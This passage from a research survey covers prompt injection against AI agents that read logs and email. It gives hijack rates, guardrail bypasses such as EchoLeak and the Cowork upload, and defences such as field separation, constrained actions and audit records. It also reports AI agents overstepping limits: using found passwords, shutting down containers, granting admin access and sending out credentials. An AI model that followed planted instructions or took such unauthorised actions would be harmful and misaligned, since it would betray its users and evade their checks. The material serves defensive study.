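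The study has no comparison group of malicious logs without an injection. But the fake encoded orders failed in all 12 of their conditions, which suggests that the model seldom made these mistakes on its own. Pandey and Bhujang used only fixed injections and did not test an attacker who adapts to the model's answers.

### When the model can issue commands

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents that could read cloud logs and issue commands. The test used 32 log samples that contained a planted command and ten harmless samples. Each model read each sample five times, which gives 160 attack trials per model. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran.

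In the main condition, the prompt described an assistant that could investigate and fix problems. In another condition, the prompt also included an instruction not to carry out any fixes.

| Model | Issued the planted command word for word | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs | Issued the planted command despite the instruction not to fix anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
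| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials. Since it issued none on the harmless logs, the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on malicious ones, and an agent that does this needs limits on its commands even if nobody attacks it.

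Recognising an injection didn't always prevent harm. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from the planted command, then issued the rest, which would have changed a setting in a live system. Devstral followed a planted command, and its output gave as the reason that the logs documented the solution.

Tenet says it hijacked Sonnet 4.6 nine times out of ten, while Shah's result for the same model was 0%. Both could be right, because the tests differed. Shah used fixed texts and counted only exact copies of the planted command, whereas Tenet tailored its wording to the target and ran the model in a different agent program. SecurityWeek describes another Tenet test in which one AI session devised an attack on a second, and each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept. Shah's result is therefore weak evidence that Sonnet can withstand a determined attacker.

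Google's Model Armor detected none of the 32 malicious samples in the test, and Microsoft's Prompt Shield detected one, which contained the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". ProtectAI's open classifier also detected one and wrongly flagged a harmless sample. Amazon's guardrail didn't inspect tool results, so it couldn't detect any. The guardrails recognised the same commands when Shah removed the surrounding log text. A command to restore a missing permission looks normal among error messages, so it is hard for a filter to detect.

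Pasquini and colleagues had similar results with agents that run computer systems. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), text planted in monitoring data hijacked agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in 90% of attempts on average and got past three injection detectors.

These experiments used test systems, and it's less clear how much hostile text survives a real company's log processing, which may shorten or reformat fields. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a Salesforce study shown at DEF CON in 2026, catalogues the attacker-controlled fields that survive in a working log system, then tests whether text in each one reaches an agent and changes its behaviour. The abstract lists possible effects, such as suppressed alerts and false leads, but gives no success rates.

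### Why investigators can't just delete the text

Deleting the hostile text would protect the log reader but damage the investigation. If the invoice firm wants to know whether the attacker who posed as Northfield also wrote to other departments, the investigator can search every mailbox for the exact wording of the note. The wording may also show what the attacker knew about the firm, and the bank or the police may want the original as evidence. A summary can't replace the original, especially if the hostile text could have misled the model that wrote the summary.

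Models can also refuse to help with genuine evidence. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after the July 2026 attack, the safety guardrails of hosted models blocked the malicious code that Hugging Face wanted to analyse. The company instead used its own language-model agents to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. Running its own models avoided the refusals, but that alone doesn't protect the models from instructions in the evidence.

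### Keeping the text out of the model's context

The record format in the previous section stores the emails separately and puts only their hashes in the log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends logging identifiers, hashes and labels with pointers to the content, mainly because complete logs are expensive. A model that reads such a log doesn't receive the email text, so it can't follow instructions in it. This protection is lost if the model has a tool that can open the email from its pointer, and none of these studies measured how many hijackings it prevents.

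A related remedy is to show the model only certain log fields. The time, verdict and reason code come from the firm's own software, so an attacker can't write sentences in them. But a sender's display name or an email's subject line can contain whatever the attacker typed, even though it has its own labelled field.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) proposes separating log fields that an attacker can control from those that the cloud provider sets. Its agent investigates intruders who touch a decoy, a fake storage folder that no employee has a reason to open. The attacker can choose file names there, and the provider logs them exactly. Software would shorten such text, neutralise its special characters and mark where it begins and ends before it reaches a model. The prototype groups events using only fields from the provider but doesn't implement the rest, so the full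 remedy hasn't been measured.

The best result for this approach comes from research on monitoring data, where *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that a sanitiser designed around the data's structure blocked the attacks without hurting the agents' normal performance. Monitoring data is probably easier to clean than email, since an agent can usually diagnose a fault without reading free text from strangers. An investigator who wants to know what an attacker wrote would still need the original data.

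### Labels, encoding and filters

Labelling isn't enough. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, the fake ending still corrupted three-quarters of the summaries despite the tags and warning. Tenet found the same weakness in an earlier attack through Sentry. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the agents ran the planted code even when their prompt told them to ignore untrusted data.

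Encoding the stored text, for example in Base64, would stop a web page or log viewer from treating it as a link or as formatting, and would also have stopped Tenable's punctuation trick. But an assistant asked to explain the entry may well decode it. None of the studies tested encoding as a defence. Pandey and Bhujang's fake encoded orders don't count as a test, because the text after the prefix was in plain English.

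Filtering log entries before an agent reads them can work well against some attacks. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested a model-based filter of this kind on 200 malicious log entries and 1,000 harmless ones. The filter caught 94.5% of the malicious entries, compared with 25.0% for the same model without the guardrail software, and blocked one harmless entry. The median time per entry rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds.

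This result looks far better than the one or zero detections out of 32 in Shah's test, but Koutidis and colleagues used attacks that were easier to recognise. They took them from collections of jailbreaks, which mostly ask for harmful content and look out of place in a log, whereas Shah's most effective texts resembled normal repair instructions.

Blocking an entry also hides it from the main model, so an attacker could add an obvious injection to an intrusion to keep the assistant from analysing it. Seymour lists this kind of denial of analysis among the possible effects. A blocked entry should therefore go to a person instead of disappearing from the report.

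### Taking away the power to make changes

Shah recommends giving debugging agents only the tools they need and requiring a person to confirm every change, but didn't measure the effect of either. Limiting tools helps because an agent that can't change DNS records can't redirect a company's email, whatever it reads. Shah did test an instruction not to carry out fixes, which nearly eliminated cases of models following the attacker's instructions verbatim, except with Llama. Llama could still make the changes because the instruction didn't remove its tools.

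Koutidis and colleagues tested a stricter limit. Their model can only choose an action from a short list, such as blocking a network address or stopping a program, and supply the target; it can't write commands. Ordinary software checks the target's format and builds the command from a template.

In a live test with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. In 36 cases, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address. In four, it proposed blocking an address when it should have proposed disabling a user account. In the remaining case, it proposed stopping a program but named the wrong kind of target, which the format check would have rejected. The system carried out none of the 41 actions because each needed manual approval and nobody gave it.

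The test therefore shows that the software can limit the form of an action, but it provides little evidence about prompt injection, because the paper mentions only one alert with an inserted instruction. The list of permitted actions also includes deleting files and disabling users, so a hijacked model could still do damage with a permitted action and a valid target, for example by blocking an important customer's address.

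Tenet has released a free tool, agent-jackstop, that blocks outgoing network connections by default and requires a person to approve every command. Blocking connections should stop the attacks through Datadog and Sentry, in which the agent downloads a program. It probably wouldn't stop the DNS change if the company has allowed the agent to connect to Cloudflare. Requiring approval could stop that change if the analyst notices that the proposed repair is false. The press reports on Ghostjacking give no attack success rate with the tool installed.

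Pandey and Bhujang's experiment showed that removing an agent's tools does not make its reports more accurate either. An analyst who relies on a corrupted summary may close the case.

The invoice firm could sensibly combine several of these remedies, although none of the studies tested the combination. The log assistant would see only the fields that the firm's own software writes, and it could not change anything. An investigator who needed the wording of the Northfield note would open the stored email in a viewer that shows plain text without working links. If there were too many emails to read, a model without tools, like the quarantined model in CaMeL, could extract the account number from each, but the investigator would have to check any important number against the email itself.

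## Evidence from products in use and from incidents

Several companies run guardrails like these in products with many customers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and AWS (Amazon's cloud business) have published documents explaining how they divide the work among their checks. Anthropic has also published error rates.

### Anthropic's limits and classifiers

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* puts containment first, limiting what an agent can reach whatever it tries to do. Claude Code works on the user's computer, where its sandbox lets it write only inside the project folder and denies network connections by default. Claude Cowork, a similar agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that contains only the folders the user chooses to share. Stored credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they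 hold even if an injection has misled the model.

Guardrails have to be in force from the start. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let Claude Code run code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a settings file in a downloaded project could start an attacker's program before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads such files only after the user has answered.

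Claude Code's auto mode removes most requests for the user's approval and adds two model-based checks, both described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A probe scans tool results for injections. If it detects one, it adds a warning to the agent's context but leaves the injected text there. A classifier then judges the agent's proposed actions against the user's request and more than twenty rules, such as bans on mass deletion and on sending internal data outside, so a single verdict covers both task scope and authorisation.

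The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. A malicious email can mislead the agent but can't reach the classifier directly, which removes much of the problem with guardrail models that read the attacker's text. However, the classifier can't tell where an argument in a tool call came from. If the clerk had asked for Northfield's invoice to be paid, the classifier would receive that request and a payment to account 7731, but not the hidden line that supplied the account number.

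File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the program stops if nobody is there.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injections against Claude Opus 4.7, one attempt | Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark | About 0.1% succeeded |
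| The same, after 100 adaptive attempts | The same benchmark | About 5–6% succeeded |
| Auto mode on real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Auto mode on synthetic attempts to send out data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Auto mode on employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked |

Only the first two rows are attack success rates for prompt injection. They measure the defences in and around the model, without the sandbox. The rise from 0.1% to 5–6% is roughly what the earlier calculation for repeated attempts predicts, given that the 0.1% may be heavily rounded.

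The 17% is the share of overeager actions that the classifier missed, and it doesn't measure attacks. An action is overeager when the agent exceeds what the user allowed in order to finish the task, for instance by using a password it found. Anthropic collected 52 such actions from its employees' sessions, and the classifier missed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

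Anthropic accepted more missed overeager actions in auto mode in exchange for fewer false refusals. The classifier's quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of these actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags, which reduces false refusals to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. The choice is understandable because nearly all calls are harmless, but Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on important infrastructure.

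*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a later test of auto mode itself, in which Trajectory Labs, a firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With the permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded, or about two in 2,160 attempts. Almost all of the resistance therefore came from the models, and the test can't show how much auto mode adds. The comparison is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, so they weren't adapted to any of the systems in the test.

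Another firm, Apollo Research, attacked auto mode with synthetic failures and data thefts and gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement probably extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared.

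One outside result is much less favourable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a false-negative rate of 81% in 128 scenarios where the user's permission was ambiguous. Many of the risky changes never reached auto mode's classifier because the agent made them by editing files in the project. The scenarios were ambiguous by design, so 81% isn't an estimate for everyday work. But the result shows how much a false-negative rate depends on which cases are tested and whether actions that bypass the check are counted.

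### How well people review

Firms cannot rely on escalating every risky action to a person, because people often approve actions carelessly. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

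The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been more careless than people at work. Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most prompts are for harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. People may review a whole plan more carefully than the fiftieth command, which is a reason to escalate rarely. The finance manager who telephoned Northfield would probably be a less reliable check if they had to approve fifty payments a day.

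### A critic and a list of sites in Chrome

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains how Google protects the Gemini agent in its browser. A planning model reads web pages and proposes actions. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, vetoes any action that doesn't serve the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, for the same reason that Anthropic hides tool results from its classifier. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and can revise its plan. After repeated failures, it can return control to the user.

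Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function that reads no untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant. In the full design, the agent can read some sites without acting on them, and can also click and type on others. An agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a basket at a grocer's couldn't pass the data to a third site. Google first released a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent can both read and act. Ordinary code also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an attacker could make the model hide private data in a new address.

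In Chrome, a classifier checks every page for injections while the planner works, and Chrome won't act on content the classifier has flagged. The user has to confirm before the agent opens a banking or medical site or signs in with a stored password. The agent is also supposed to ask before making a payment or sending a message.

Once the clerk has asked for the invoice to be paid, the critic, like other task-scope checks, is unlikely to block a payment to account 7731, so the clerk's confirmation is the last check. Parker publishes no detection or false refusal rates, so readers can't tell how often each layer works. Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

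### Filters from Microsoft and AWS

Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in programs such as Word and Outlook, blocks malicious prompts from users and ignores any planted instructions it detects in documents.

AWS sells a filtering service, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, and leaves customers to make many of the decisions about where to apply it. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* recommends filtering everything that reaches the agent, and says customers most often forget to filter content retrieved from outside sources. Customers can also list denied topics, which work like the blocklist in Uber's guardrail. AWS warns that vague descriptions of these topics cause false refusals, which lead frustrated teams to weaken the guardrail or switch it off.

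Developers can easily apply the filter to the wrong part of a prompt. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that developers who call a model directly must put tags around the user's input, or the filter won't look for prompt attacks. According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, the guardrail checks only the text inside the tags. A developer who tags only a clerk's request therefore leaves a supplier's email in the same prompt unchecked.

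### What the products record

The complete block record in the section on audit logs contains the information an investigator mainly needs. The next table compares it with the documented fields of two products. The Copilot column comes from Microsoft's list of common audit properties and its log schemas. The AWS column combines AWS's *GuardrailTrace* (2026), *GuardrailTraceAssessment* and *GuardrailContentFilter*.

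| Question | Copilot audit record | AWS guardrail trace |
|---|---|---|
| Who was asking, and for what? | User, time and application, but only an ID for the prompt | No field for the user |
| What arrived, and from where? | Each file, email or site that Copilot accessed; `XPIADetected` marks one with a suspected injection | No field for the source |
| What did the agent propose? | The kind of access, such as read or modify | `modelOutput`, the model's output |
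| Which rule refused it? | `PolicyDetails`, if a policy blocked access to a file; `JailbreakDetected` for a suspicious prompt | The type of filter, such as `PROMPT_ATTACK`, with its confidence and strength |
| What was the decision? | Success or failure for each resource | `BLOCKED` or `NONE` for each filter |
| Who approved it? | No common field | No field |

Copilot's record is better for tracing an attack because it links a user to the documents Copilot read. The AWS trace has more detail about the filter's verdict, but the customer has to link it to a user and a source. Neither has a reason code for an action outside the user's task. `XPIADetected` and `PROMPT_ATTACK` both correspond to "failed sanitation", and `PolicyDetails` is the closest match for "invalid authorisation".

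In an AWS trace, the value `NONE` can mean either that the filter found nothing or that it found an attack and let it through, because AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* lets customers choose to report content without blocking it. The optional field `detected` distinguishes the two cases. The trace doesn't include text that the customer never sent to the filter.

Microsoft keeps the text of conversations out of the audit log. Its announcement of a guide for investigators calls the records "metadata-first" (Microsoft, 2026), and TechInformed reports that the guide refers investigators to other Microsoft tools for the text of prompts and answers. Leaving the text out also protects a language model that reads the log, as the previous section explained. AWS, by contrast, advises customers to log the full content of blocked requests so that they can study false refusals. Customers who later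 let an agent read those logs make an attack like Ghostjacking possible.

In the Microsoft guide, investigators first establish who used which service and when, then examine the documents involved, and then evaluate alerts. A positive `JailbreakDetected` indicates a possible attack, not a confirmed one. More than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour is worth checking, but a busy employee or a test can produce the same number. The guide also includes searches for agents that don't authenticate their users, because an investigator may never learn who instructed such an agent.

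### Leaks that looked authorised

The fields above are most useful when a guardrail has noticed something. Anthropic describes two leaks in which its checks had nothing to notice.

In February 2026, a participant in Anthropic's own security exercise emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions for Claude Code to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the employee had entered the prompt, the instruction to send the credentials appeared to be part of the task. Anthropic concludes that only limits on access to files and network connections would have helped. When staff later shared the prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that internal agents also read Slack, so the team added a marker to the thread to show whether any agent had read it.

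An outside researcher reported the other leak, which was in Claude Cowork. A file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork can't work without connecting to Anthropic. Anthropic responded with a stricter authorisation check, which accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

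Data theft through prompt injection is hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool result makes an agent send out data, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call". An investigator would need to know which account received the files and what the agent had read shortly before. Isolation can make the investigation harder, because a company's usual security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs, but only after the fact.

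### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. According to Metomic, until Microsoft patched the flaw, an attacker could extract data by sending the victim an email. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but Copilot had to retrieve the email while answering one of the victim's questions.

Microsoft's classifier was supposed to stop emails containing injected instructions, but Aim's researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. The instructions made Copilot put private data from its context into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The victim's browser then automatically loaded the image through a Microsoft service that the page's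 security rules trusted, sending the data to the attacker.

This attack resembles the polite note from Northfield, but it occurred in a real product. In both cases, nothing in the wording was obviously addressed to a machine. It also resembles the Cowork leak, because the data left through a service that the network rules allowed. Microsoft said that no customers were affected. In today's audit format, the classifier's mistake would leave `XPIADetected` unset, so a search for alerts would miss the attack. The email should still appear among the resources Copilot accessed, so it makes sense to search those first, as Microsoft's guide does.

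### Files that Copilot read without a log entry

That method fails if the list of resources is incomplete. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security firm Pistachio found that Copilot could summarise a file without the audit log recording the access. He only had to ask Copilot not to include a link to the file in its answer. A dishonest employee could have used this to read confidential files unnoticed before leaving the company, and an injection could presumably have contained the same request.

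Microsoft corrected the fault in August 2025. According to Korman, another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem a year earlier, and Microsoft told Korman it had no plans to notify customers. Companies may therefore still hold logs from that period without knowing that entries are missing. A hash chain can't reveal such gaps, but comparing the logs with a second record might.

*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a possible second record of the files Copilot consulted. Some of the compliance records that Microsoft stores in users' mailboxes now list those files. If the same software produces this list and the one in the audit log, both could have the same gap.

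### Attacks that nobody counts

Nearly all the error rates for deployed products come from the company that sells the product or from firms it hired. Anthropic has published some unflattering figures, including the 17%, but it still decides what to test and what to release. Calculating a miss rate also requires knowing which cases were attacks. Nobody knows this in customers' daily work, because a successful attack can look like normal activity. EchoLeak became known because researchers looked for it, and there is no good way to estimate how many similar attacks have gone unnoticed.

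Blocked attacks should be easier to count, but companies publish very little about them. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of auto mode sessions since mid-May had at least one block, and presents this as evidence that the check is useful. But with a false refusal rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one block. Readers can't interpret the figure without knowing how long the sessions were and how many of the blocks were correct.

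Anthropic also describes three overeager actions by Claude that were blocked during internal use. Claude had tried to publish an internal report on a public site, shut down around two thousand running containers, and grant full administrative control when someone had asked for read-only access to billing. These are good examples of scope and authorisation checks at work, but none involved an attacker. None of the four companies' documents includes a count of the injections its guardrail blocked for customers, or of the legitimate actions it blocked by mistake.

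### Log-keeping duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs, though not to publish them. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

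These duties have not started yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Under the EU AI Act, an assistant that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but one that only pays invoices probably isn't. Article 12, which covers logging for high-risk systems, doesn't require a reason code for each refusal or a tamper-evident log, so a company could comply and still be unable to reconstruct an injection. A company that relies on Microsoft's audit logs might also have to export them, because Microsoft keeps logs of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, slightly less than the six months the Act requires.
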